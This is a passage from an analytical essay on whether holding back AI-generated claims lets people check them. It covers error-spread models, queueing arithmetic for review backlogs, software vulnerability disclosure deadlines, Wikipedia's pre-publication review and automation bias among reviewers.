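
The number m measures how strongly errors persist among people, n measures how strongly AI errors enter society, and γ is the weight that retraining gives to older data. The first two depend on four other quantities:

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α

n = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and δ is the share of error that checking or forgetting removes in each round. Amplification, α, is above 1 if sharing and ranking algorithms make errors grow as they circulate. Finally, κ is the share of the AI's error that a filter removes before release, so a hold would raise κ if somebody checked the output during that time.

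Errors die out if m + n is below 1. The retraining weight γ doesn't appear in this condition, so it affects how long errors last but not whether they eventually disappear.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people get half their information from AI, checking removes a fifth of the error each round, and amplification is 1.2. With no filter, m is 0.48 and n is 0.40. The total is 0.88, so errors die out. But if γ is 0.9, they eventually shrink by only 2% a round and take about 34 rounds to halve. Without any AI, they would halve in 17 rounds. The AI slows this decline by returning old errors to people who might otherwise have forgotten them. A filter that removed half of the AI's error would cut the halving time to about 12 rounds.

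Bos and Bosi's equations don't support their stronger claim that feedback from AI can turn small errors into a self-reinforcing collapse and that heavier use of AI requires more filtering. The total m + n is a weighted average of α(1 − δ), which describes how errors would behave without AI, and (1 − δ)(1 − κ), which is always below 1. The total can therefore reach 1 only if errors would persist even without AI, and in that case using more AI lowers it. If errors would die out without AI, no filtering is required, however much AI people use.

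This happens because the AI in the feedback version makes no fresh errors. It averages its own past error with society's, and an average can't be larger than both numbers. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI that adds the same amount of error every round and doesn't retrain. If m is below 1, society's error then settles at a fixed level. With the numbers above, that level is 77% of the AI's own error, and a filter that removed half of the AI's error would halve that level.

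The model also makes the strong assumption that AI companies retrain on whatever society produces, without trying to remove bad data. Its equations are an approximation that works when beliefs are close to the truth, so they are a poor guide to a collapse in which errors have become large. The model gives a plausible reason why errors could last longer when AI systems learn from the public record, but it is not evidence that collapse is coming.

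### How many people pass an error on

Orban, in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, treats errors more like infections. His R, which is unrelated to Singh's, is the average number of further errors that one error causes:

R = b(1 − p)(1 − t)(1 + gpt)

The number of onward recipients is b. Provenance, p, is the chance that information carries a secure record of where it came from and how it has changed. The chance that a recipient detects and stops an error is t, and g measures how provenance and detection interact. Errors die out if R is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1.

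Without provenance records, p is zero and t must exceed 1 − 1/b. That means catching more than 90% of errors when there are ten recipients, and more than 98% when there are fifty. A modest error rate can therefore be a problem for material that many people reuse. If a typical summary has no onward recipients, b is zero and its errors don't spread, even if nobody checks them.

The interaction term has the opposite of its intended effect. Orban uses it to show that provenance and detection help each other, since a clear record makes checking easier, but a positive g makes R larger. With b = 10 and p = t = 0.7, R is 0.90 without the term, so errors die out. Setting g to 1 raises R to 1.34, so they multiply. Orban's example, with b = 10, p = 0.5 and g = 1, requires a detection rate of 0.86, but 0.80 would be enough without the term. Dividing by the last bracket instead of multiplying by it would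 give the intended effect.

The formula also gives too much weight to provenance, since a secure record of where the stroke claim came from wouldn't make it true. Orban proposes the formula without data to support it. He suggests a 12-week trial in which researchers would plant harmless false claims in made-up applications to 20 grant panels and measure how far the claims spread.

Orban also claims that laborious checking leads to paralysis, which he calls the "Freezing Equilibrium". In his example, an environmental agency can verify 200 permit assessments a year, at 40 hours each. AI then helps consultants submit 2,000. The analysts can't tell good assessments from bad ones without a full review, and they would be blamed for approving a fraudulent one. They therefore put off decisions, and development stalls.

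This could happen, but it depends on what reviewers are rewarded for. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, engineers had a target for merging more changes, and reviewers approved more of them without comment. An official who can be punished for a bad approval but not for a delay has good reason to wait. Orban's argument holds only where reviewers are in the official's position, and he doesn't show how common that is.

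### Which errors can be reversed

A critic of premise 2 could say that most errors are harmless, or that someone notices them quickly and fixes them easily. Court cases offer some support for this. Charlotin told AFP, in the report The Straits Times carried, that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotes in a brief and fined the lawyer $1,000, but still granted part of the motion.

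*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies 100 fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that such errors are not minor, because readers use citations to find the evidence for a claim, and later researchers will waste time looking for sources that don't exist or will copy the false citations. I find this convincing when an argument depends on the invented source, but less so for a decorative reference in an introduction, which could be removed without changing any of the paper's conclusions.

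False claims may also stop spreading by themselves. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed 126,301 chains of sharing on Twitter. People shared older rumours less, and the decline with age was steeper for false rumours than for true ones. But users didn't seem to be identifying the false ones, since sharing declined less for false rumours than for true ones after they had passed through many people. A false rumour can die out because people lose interest, while those who believed it still do.

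Errors are easiest to reverse when they are in one place that somebody controls. A software team can usually restore an earlier version of its code, and a hospital can edit its own web page in a minute. In such cases, it is often reasonable to release first and correct later, as long as the correction comes before anyone acts on the error or builds on it.

Errors in court filings are somewhat harder to undo. The other side has a strong reason to check the citations, and the judge can catch a fake before ruling. But checking costs money, and New York judge Linda Kevins has complained that invented cases waste the time of the court and the opposing party. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) counts six American courts that noted fake citations or quotes on a single day, and adds that other courts miss them or don't record them.

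Errors that people have copied into independent newsletters, papers and databases are even harder to undo, because no single correction reaches every copy. Premise 2 is true of these errors, although they may do little harm if nobody relies on the copies.

The worst errors are those that lead someone to do something irreversible. If a patient reads that the new drug prevents strokes and stops taking the medicine that actually does, correcting the web page won't undo a resulting stroke. In a software case that Haber cites, someone uploaded a package under a name that AI had invented, and programmers downloaded it thousands of times before anyone detected it. If the package had been malicious, removing it from the website would not have repaired their computers.

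How far an error spreads is a poor measure of how important it is to stop it before release. A misspelt author's name could appear in thousands of reference lists and harm nobody, while a wrong dose could kill the first person who acts on it. The hospital has the strongest reason to hold summaries that contain advice patients may act on the same day. Holding the rest would delay true information as well as errors.

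## What a fixed delay achieves

The third premise is that holding a claim back gets it properly checked. Under a latency floor, this requires a reviewer to reach each claim before the delay ends. Whether that happens depends largely on how fast claims arrive and how fast reviewers can check them. A steady excess of claims has a very different effect from a brief rush.

### A steady excess

Suppose 100 claims arrive at a website every day, reviewers can check 80 a day, and the site publishes each claim after seven days unless a reviewer has found it false. The reviewers check the oldest claims first. Assume for now that they catch every error in the claims they check, which is the most favorable case for the delay.

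On day 1 the reviewers leave 20 claims unchecked, and the backlog grows by another 20 every day, so after t days it contains 20t claims. The reviewers check 80 claims a day, so a claim that arrives on day t waits about 20t/80, or t/4, days for its check. A claim from day 20, for example, waits five days. For the first four weeks, the reviewers check every claim before publication. A claim from day 28 waits the full seven days, and after that the holds expire before the reviewers reach the claims.

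If the reviewers skip claims that the site has already published, they can still check 80 of each day's 100 claims in time, and the site publishes the other 20 unchecked. If they check every claim in order, every claim they reach after about day 35 is already public, so the hold no longer prevents any errors from being published, even though they still check 80 claims a day.

A longer hold only postpones the problem. If V claims arrive each day, reviewers can check C of them and the hold lasts H days, time starts running out after

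H × C / (V − C) days

That is 28 days for a seven-day hold and 56 days for a fourteen-day hold. After that, reviewers can check at most 80% of claims in time, because C is 80% of V. The site could reach the same share with a one-day hold if reviewers checked 80 of each day's new claims and left the rest unchecked. The other six days of a seven-day hold would only make every true claim wait longer.

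The gap is much wider at the hospital, where the model writes forty summaries a day and the pharmacist can check four. Under a seven-day hold, some of the first day's summaries would be released before she could check them. From then on, she could check at most a tenth of the summaries before release, however long the hold was.

With an approval gate and no expiry rule, the site publishes nothing unchecked, but its backlog grows by 20 claims a day. After a year, the backlog is 7,300 claims and a new one waits about three months. The site has published 80% of the year's claims. Under the floor, reviewers could have checked the same share, but the site would have published the other 20% unread. If one claim in ten is false, the 20 claims left over each day include about two false ones and 18 true ones, so neither choice is obviously right.

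### Bursts and spare capacity

A delay helps much more when claims arrive in a burst. Suppose 400 claims arrive on one day and 40 a day after that, and reviewers check 80 a day. They have 320 left after the first day. The backlog then shrinks by 40 a day and is gone after eight more days. The reviewers finish the original 400 on day 5, within a seven-day hold. Without a hold, 320 unchecked claims would have been public on the first evening.

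Over those nine days, 720 claims arrive and the reviewers can check exactly 720. The hold works because the reviewers have spare capacity on the quiet days, which they can use to check claims from the busy one. It would not work if every day were busy, because they would have no spare capacity.

It isn't always clear which case applies. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day look like a burst. If they were a one-off, a long enough hold would have given experts time to work through the results that lacked complete Lean proofs. If OpenAI's models produce another few hundred every couple of months, experts may never catch up.

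Smaller bursts happen all the time, even where arrivals average less than capacity. Ten claims may arrive in one hour and none in the next, and some take much longer to check than others. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the average time between a claim's arrival and the end of its check. In its standard form, it describes one reviewer who takes claims in order, with random arrivals and random checking times:

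average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose the reviewer can check 80 claims a day. If 40 arrive each day, a claim takes an average of 1/40 of a day to get through review. The average rises to a quarter of a day with 76 arrivals, a full day with 79 and ten days with 79.9. At 80, it grows without limit. The last few claims a day cause nearly all of the increase because they use up the slack the reviewer needs to catch up after falling behind.

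In the same model, the chance that a seven-day hold expires before the check is done is about one in a thousand with 79 arrivals a day and about one in two with 79.9. These are long-run figures, and a queue so close to its limit can take years to reach them. But they suggest that a site should set a hold's length by how uneven its arrivals are and keep some reviewing time free.

If the excess is permanent, the site has to do something besides wait, such as accepting fewer claims, adding reviewers or choosing which claims most need a check. If ten of each day's 100 claims are false and reviewers check 80 regardless of risk, they will catch eight of the ten on average. If an automatic screen could pick out 20 claims that were almost certainly true, the reviewers could check the other 80 and catch all ten. But the screen has to be accurate, because any false claim it passes goes out with no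 human check.

### Deadlines for software flaws

The software security field has used timed holds for years, mainly to give a program's vendor or maintainers time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. At Anthropic, the hold starts when the flaw is reported. A person has generally confirmed the flaw by then, so most of the checking is supposed to be done. The exceptions are unreviewed reports, which maintainers have to check before fixing the flaw.

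The usual deadline has been 90 days, a convention made popular by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws. From 2021, the team's *90+30 policy* gave a vendor up to 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it. If a vendor released a fix on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77.

In November 2026, Project Zero replaced this with a fixed date, as Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines the same month. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had left timelines "open-ended by default" a year earlier, because OpenAI expected AI to find more complex bugs that might take longer to resolve.

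| Policy | Length of the hold | If there is no fix when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Up to 90 days for a fix, then 30 more | Publish, with up to 14 days' grace if a fix is close |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Publish |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Publish, with a possible 14-day extension if a fix is progressing |
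| OpenAI, June 2025 | No fixed limit | Keep holding, unless OpenAI decides to publish |

Project Zero chose a fixed date partly to reduce the work of making decisions. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, it had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed, sometimes after several rounds of argument, and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero said that such negotiations were "quickly becoming unmanageable". A fixed date requires no negotiation. This is an advantage of latency floors over approval gates, since a floor takes almost no work to run however many items arrive.

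A fixed date also pressures vendors to patch flaws, because publication of an unpatched flaw hurts them. By the start of 2020, 97.7% of Project Zero's reports were leading to a fix within the 90-day deadline, according to a Project Zero post quoted by Security Magazine. The team credited its policy with getting vendors to patch serious flaws much faster. There was no comparison group, but the explanation is believable.

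The hospital's delay would create a different incentive from the software deadline. When a summary's hold expires, the site publishes it, which is what the people who produced it wanted. They therefore have some reason to wait for the hold to expire and none to hurry the check. A fixed delay would create a similar incentive to the deadline only if summaries were rejected when the hold expired, and it would then work more like an approval gate.

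### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. That is about one in eight of those reported and fewer than one in fifty of the candidates its models had found. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their review. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting because of limited capacity.

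These figures understate how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many reports were recent and patches take time to write. Some candidates will also turn out to be false or unimportant. The comparison with Project Zero's 97.7% is therefore unfair, especially as the two sets of reports went to different maintainers. Still, earlier counts were also low. The security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings five months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. It calculated that only 9.8% of all findings had reached a maintainer.

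Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic had disclosed 530 high-severity and critical flaws to maintainers in about a month. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, in an average of two weeks. That average excludes the 455 flaws that were still unpatched, some of which may have taken much longer. It would therefore be a poor guide to how long a hold should last, even though it is well under a 30-day deadline.

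Anthropic attributes the bottleneck to how quickly people can sort findings, report them, and design and deploy patches. In terms of the earlier example, each step is a queue that feeds the next. A 90-day hold gives a maintainer time to catch up after a busy month, but it can't help one who receives more reports every month than they can fix.

When Anthropic announced its shorter disclosure deadlines, it also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the existing 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. These flaws were supposed to be published when the limit expired. Extending the deadline was probably better for users than publishing a batch of unfixed flaws, but a publisher facing hundreds of expired, unread summaries might also find it hard to follow its rule of publishing on expiry.

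Vendors consulted by Project Zero before it set its new schedule worried that strict dates might lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported first, even when someone else had reported a worse one. They also warned that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, cyber researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". Deadlines could also distort priorities in fact-checking. If the pharmacist always takes the summary closest to expiry, she may spend her half-hour on a diet tip while a summary with a wrong dose waits.

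### When a secret won't keep

Anthropic and Project Zero are shortening their deadlines even though maintainers are falling behind, because they say secrecy now protects users for less time. Keeping a software flaw secret is useful only while attackers don't know about it, and AI helps them find the same flaw independently. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months.

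The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives examples from the security researcher Himanshu Anand. In April he reported a flaw that let customers of an online store get products for free, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw so that distributors could prepare patches together. Others found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Anand chose these striking cases to make a point, so they don't show how often embargoes fail. Google's *Expanding Transparency* has broader evidence of rediscovery. The company's bug bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

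Even a patch can reveal a flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Anand built a working exploit from React's published patches in 30 minutes with a language model's help, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. Project Zero has dropped its extra 30 days partly for this reason, although Anthropic has kept its own 30-day wait.

The main risk for the hospital is that somebody else publishes the same mistake. Haber points out that two people who ask the same model may get the same invented case, and this applies to medical summaries too. If five health sites use one model to summarise the blood-pressure trial, they may all get the false claim about strokes, and a hold at one site won't protect readers of the other four. The hospital still has good reason to check its own page, since patients trust it and may act on it.

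### Rate limits

A rate limit deals with a lasting excess more directly. If the website in the first example accepts only 80 claims a day, its reviewers can keep up, at least on average. The other 20 claims stay with whoever produced them, who then has a reason to send the best or most important claims first.

The reporting pace that Anthropic tries to agree on with software projects works in a similar way, with an exemption for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Resilient Cyber reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Much of the backlog therefore remains with Anthropic. In the November figures, about 28,000 candidate flaws had not been sent to an outside firm for review or directly to a maintainer.

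Anthropic has also tried the other two remedies, selection and added capacity. It describes using Claude to criticise early findings, remove duplicates and rank the rest by priority, before its own researchers validated each one by hand. As the number of findings grew, it brought in outside researchers. Human review still limits the rate of disclosure, which suggests that a delay alone would not be enough.

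The Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, had less control over how many reports it received. SecurityWeek reports that it paused new submissions after a flood of AI-assisted research. Pausing submissions protects reviewers completely, but it turns away reports of serious flaws along with trivial ones. A cap on each sender may be fairer, though it does little when many people report the same flaw. In Anand's case, a limit of one report per person would still have let all eleven reports through.

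A cap on the number of reports also won't hold reviewers' workload steady if the reports get longer and take more time to read. Google says the average report to its programme is now three times as long as before, because AI agents write reports as well as finding bugs. A site might have to limit length too, or ask for evidence in a form that a reviewer can test quickly.

### Pauses of seconds or minutes

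Some proposals use a much shorter delay, between a person's decision to share something and the moment it reaches others. That is too short for anyone to repeat an experiment. But it could make people think again, put them off sharing altogether, or give a platform time to check the post, and these effects are easy to confuse.

Alassad and Agarwal (2024), in *Reducing COVID-19 Misinformation Spread by Introducing Information Diffusion Delay Using Agent-based Modeling*, recommend a delay of three minutes. They built a simulation from 16,383 tweets related to protests against Michigan's COVID-19 lockdown. In it, two groups of monitors respond to 250 units of misinformation passing between communities of users. With no delay, the monitors already handle 243 of the 250, so a delay could help them with at most seven more.

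The case for three minutes is weak even within the simulation. The paper lists how many connected users the monitors can handle on each of 15 links between communities. The totals are 491 with no delay, 411 with a three-minute delay and 818 with a six-minute delay. On every link, three minutes does worse than no delay and six minutes does better. The no-delay figures come from a separate calculation, so they may not be meant for direct comparison, but nothing in the table supports three minutes as the best choice.

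The numbers rise with the delay because the equation multiplies by it. Alassad and Agarwal assume that the monitors will handle more misinformation if they have more time. Their simulation contains no users who reflect during the pause, so the whole benefit comes from the checking they assume. This assumption is premise 3, so the simulation can't be evidence for it.

Like the simpler formula above, the paper's queueing formula gives waiting times that grow without limit as the workload approaches capacity. The paper lists an infinite response time for two of the six communities where monitors could be stationed in the model. In a queue, this means that work arrives faster than anyone can handle it, so three extra minutes would not prevent the backlog from growing.

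The evidence from people's judgements is also limited. The link between slower answers and better accuracy in *Interrupting the Chain* may only reflect differences between people who chose to take their time and those who didn't, and participants weren't asked whether they would share anything. Any benefit from the extra time would have come from reflection, since there was no checking and no change in volume.

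In the same study, people got worse at spotting fake news as they went on, from 71.2% correct in their first ten answers to 60.9% in answers 21 to 30. But the 504 participants gave 2,438 judgements, an average of fewer than five each, so those who reached the twenty-first item were an unusual minority. The decline may therefore be a weak reason to show people fewer items.

Experiments that assign people to pause provide better evidence about reflection. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news* (2020), Lisa Fazio asked some of her 501 online participants to explain why each headline was true or false before they said how likely they were to share it. They were less willing to share false headlines than participants who weren't asked to explain. Reflection is the likely cause, although participants only stated their intentions and didn't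 actually share anything. Fazio's pause also came with a task, so a countdown alone might do much less.

A prompt can work without any pause at the moment of sharing. In a field experiment reported in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021) privately messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links from Breitbart or Infowars, asking each user how accurate one non-political headline was. Over the next day, the users shared news from somewhat more trustworthy sources. The experiment measured the reputation of the sources, not whether the individual stories were true. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier online version with 1,583 people and found only a small effect.

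The best field experiment on interrupting people before they post concerns rudeness. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Matthew Katsaros and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider drafts its software had flagged as offensive. Users deleted 9% of those drafts and revised 22%. People who got the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who didn't. This is good evidence that a well-timed interruption can make people think again. However, writers can spot an insult just by rereading their message, while rereading the hospital's summary wouldn't reveal that the trial never measured strokes.

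### Sharing less

Other interventions seem to work mainly by making sharing more trouble, rather than by making users reflect. Before the 2020 American election, Twitter changed its retweet button so that users first saw a box inviting them to add a comment. Twitter reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets, which include a comment, rose by 26%, while the combined total fell by 20%. But 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word of agreement, which suggests that many users gave little thought to what they shared.

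Less sharing can be useful, but it affects true news as well as false. In *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024), Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales found that after the same change, sharing fell more for left-wing news outlets than for right-wing ones, and people also visited news websites less. A uniform delay may therefore have uneven effects, because some people are more easily put off than others.

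Twitter also tried asking users whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. The company said people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. Opening an article is closer to checking, since a reader may notice that the headline misrepresents the story. But people may open an article without reading it, and someone who reads a false article to the end may find it more convincing.

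In April 2020, WhatsApp introduced a rate limit that stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already gone through at least five forwards. WhatsApp reported that the number of such messages fell by 70%. This figure compares forwarding before and after the limit, and the pandemic was also changing what people sent, but the fall is large enough that the limit probably caused much of it. Because messages are encrypted, WhatsApp couldn't check their contents, so the limit applied equally to false cures and accurate advice.

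A forwarding limit can nevertheless give other people time to respond. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated the spread of messages using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Limits slowed messages considerably, but highly viral ones still eventually reached most of the network. Fact-checkers could use the extra days to publish a correction if they had heard about the rumour and weren't already behind with others.

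## Whether human reviewers catch errors before release

Premise 3, that holding a claim back gets it properly checked, is more plausible for an approval gate than for a fixed delay, because a gate releases nothing until somebody approves it. But reviewers can approve claims they haven't really checked, and they miss some errors even when they do check.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer can stop an error only if they are able to find it and free to act on it. For the hospital's summaries, that requires:

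- a named reviewer, so that somebody is answerable for the decision
- the exact version that will go out, since a model can introduce a new mistake while rewording an approved text
- the evidence, which here means the trial itself
- enough time to compare the two
- the skill to understand both
- the power to refuse without penalty

An approval given without the necessary time, evidence, skill or authority is *nominal review*. It shows who approved the summary, but it is weak evidence that the summary is right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a similar standard for human oversight in general. What a system did must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it, and the system must respond to that person's reasons. A gate would fail this standard if the hospital published a summary even though the pharmacist had explained what was wrong with it.

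An editor who approves 200 AI summaries an hour has 18 seconds for each, while the pharmacist needs half an hour. Even if the editor is named, well qualified and free to refuse, that is only enough time to notice problems like placeholder text or a paragraph in the wrong language. The editor can't open the trial, so the review is nominal as a check on medical accuracy.

A mathematician may have a free month, the full manuscript and every right to refuse it, but lack the skill to follow a correct proof. If she approves it because the author is usually right, her review is nominal, and if she rejects it, she holds back a true result. If the review process also let her report that she couldn't tell, the proof could go to another expert or wait for a Lean version. Melissa Lee's colleague was in roughly this position with one of OpenAI's October manuscripts.

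Descriptions of a review process rarely mention the reviewer's power to refuse, so it is easy to overlook. A reviewer with a target for merging more changes, like the engineers in He and colleagues' study, has a reason to approve them regardless of the written rules.

### A gate on Wikipedia

Some of the best evidence on approval gates comes from Wikipedia. Its FlaggedRevs software hides changes by untrusted users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. People without accounts are always untrusted, and so are most newcomers. On German Wikipedia, which was the first to adopt the system, in 2008, editors become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits. Their later changes appear immediately, so only the riskier edits wait for approval.

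Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions that had adopted FlaggedRevs. They counted each edition's monthly edits for a year before and a year after it switched the system on. They estimated the trend each edition was already following, then tested whether the level or the slope changed at the switch. They had no comparison group of editions without the system, but the 17 editions adopted it at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain a change across all of them.

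The researchers measured quality using reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. Their main outcome was the number of reverted edits that had been visible to the public. Because the editions differ greatly in size, the researchers expressed each count in standard deviations, which measure how much an edition's monthly figures varied.

| Who made the edits | Immediate change in visible reverted edits | Immediate change in all edits |
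|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| First-time registered users | −1.76 | about 0 |
| Returning registered users | −0.35 (could be chance) | −0.29 (could be chance) |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 (could be chance) |

Far fewer bad edits from the two affected groups reached the public, and Tran and colleagues call the system "an unambiguous and unmitigated success" at its main job. The drop of 1.78 standard deviations shows a clear and lasting change, but not what share of bad edits the system stopped. If a count stays at one level for a year and at a lower level for the next, the drop is always two standard deviations, whether the count fell from 1,000 to 900 or from 1,000 to 10.

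The measure also misses some of the errors that matter most for premise 3, such as a false date that a reviewer approved and nobody ever caught. It did count an approved edit as visible if somebody later reverted it, so the results suggest that reviewers kept out much of what other editors would reject.

These were mostly human edits, since the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new deployments in 2017, years before generative AI became widely used. Much of what reviewers looked for was vandalism, and spotting an insult in the middle of an article takes no expertise. The age limit missing from the hospital's summary is harder to notice because the summary reads well. The Wikipedia result is good evidence that review before release can stop obvious faults, but much weaker evidence that it can stop omissions like that one.

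Critics had feared that holding edits for review would drive contributors away. Edits by people without accounts did fall. The paper says this result doesn't survive a correction for running several tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625, which suggests that it does. First-time registered users, whose edits were also held, made about as many edits as before. A separate analysis of nearly two million new editors found a tiny effect on whether they returned within 60 days. For those who had an account but whose first edits never went public, the estimated return rate was 67% before the change and fell by 2%.

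Contributors didn't become noticeably more careful either, since the share of their edits that others reverted stayed about the same. The review therefore worked by filtering out bad edits, and reviewers could not expect their job to get easier with time.

### Why Wikipedia communities resisted it

Despite these results, most Wikipedia editions have never used FlaggedRevs. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) investigates why, using 67 documents and interviews with seven people. Some editors objected on principle because the system created a class of reviewers on a site whose community had prided itself on letting anybody edit. But German Wikipedians voted 905 to 362 to keep FlaggedRevs after a year's trial.

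Editors also disagreed about what approval meant. German Wikipedia's instructions asked reviewers to keep out obvious vandalism, while some users wanted a stamp showing that an article was entirely correct. One English Wikipedia editor asked whether a reviewer who sees a claim supported by an offline book is supposed to check that the book exists. Another pointed out that most reviewers wouldn't know enough about a subject to notice the mistakes that an expert would. Anyone setting up human approval for AI summaries needs to define what reviewers check before it begins, or readers may think "approved" means that somebody checked the facts when the reviewer only looked for offensive language.

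Then there were the backlogs. The later study collected waiting times for pages with edits still awaiting review in 11 editions, including these:

| Edition | Median wait | Average wait | 5% had waited longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 26 hours | 5 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 20 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 62 days | 170 days |

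These figures overstate how long a typical edit waits for review, because an edit that waits for months will be in the queue whenever someone checks, while one that a reviewer approves in ten minutes probably won't be. Even so, the differences are very large. At the time of the 2022 study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with the right to review edits, and Russian Wikipedia had 2,422.

A pending edit also delays later ones. If a trusted editor improves an article after a newcomer has changed it, readers don't see the improvement until somebody reviews the newcomer's edit. Some smaller Wikipedia editions responded by showing everyone the latest version, reviewed or not, which removed nearly all of the protection. English Wikipedia limited pre-publication review to certain pages with a history of vandalism.

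The system declined without good evidence that it did harm. When a member of the Foundation's moderation tools team looked for the figures behind the decision to stop deploying it, they found mostly a feeling that it was bad. Hungarian Wikipedia turned it off for a while to see whether more editors would stay, and noticed no effect. But the system did cause delays, and a review process that works with nearly 20,000 reviewers may be unworkable with a few hundred.

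### Reviewers with too much to read

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, analyses what happens to review when reviewers are overloaded. The paper deals with institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anybody may submit, no machine can check correctness and mistakes can do serious harm. It measures workload as the number of submissions, V, multiplied by the reviewer time that each one needs, L. Proper review is possible only if

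V × L ≤ C

where C is the reviewer time available. Counting submissions alone would miss much of the problem. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. If AI doubles both the number of applications and the time each one needs, the workload quadruples.

When the workload exceeds C, either some items get no review or reviewers spend less time on each. The second outcome is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital has enough staff to review 100 summaries a week, ten of which are false, and reviewers catch eight of the ten. Later, 400 summaries arrive each week, 40 of them false, and each gets a quarter of the time. If reviewers now catch only one false summary in five, the hospital still records eight catches a week, but the number of false summaries reaching patients has risen from two a week to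 32.

Patent examination provides some evidence that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. Naito cites a study of promotions that reduced the hours examiners had for each application. After being promoted, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito also argues that hiring can't keep up with a workload that grows by a constant percentage. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers covers only 2.6 years of growth. The 30% rate is illustrative, and Naito describes the model as uncalibrated. Real growth may be uneven. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, a rise that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

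Naito dismisses AI checkers because somebody would have to verify the checker. This seems too strong. Experts could recheck a few hundred of the checker's decisions to estimate how often it fails, which would take much less time than repeating all of its work.

Staff who review AI output describe similar pressure. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, two information-management researchers in New Zealand, draws on an industry panel discussion they held for business students. Someone who knows how to prompt an AI system can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. The person who wrote a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but Tate and Yang say these shares have reversed. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. If burnt-out experts resign, less experienced staff who trust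 AI more may replace them and sign things off faster.

This comment article includes no survey or timings, so the 80/20 split is only an impression. But the article does suggest how review can become nominal without anyone choosing that. Each manager asks for faster work, and the expert at the end of the process has to cut something.

### Accepting the machine's answer

More time wouldn't prevent every mistake, because people sometimes accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. The pharmacist would make the first kind of error if she approved the claim about strokes despite having read the trial, and the second if she overlooked the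 missing age limit because an AI checker hadn't mentioned it.

Experts sometimes give up a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI system's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

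The paper reports automation bias in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560). But those 560 include cases in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make experts switch to a wrong answer more often, but when they did switch under time pressure, their estimates seem to have been further off.

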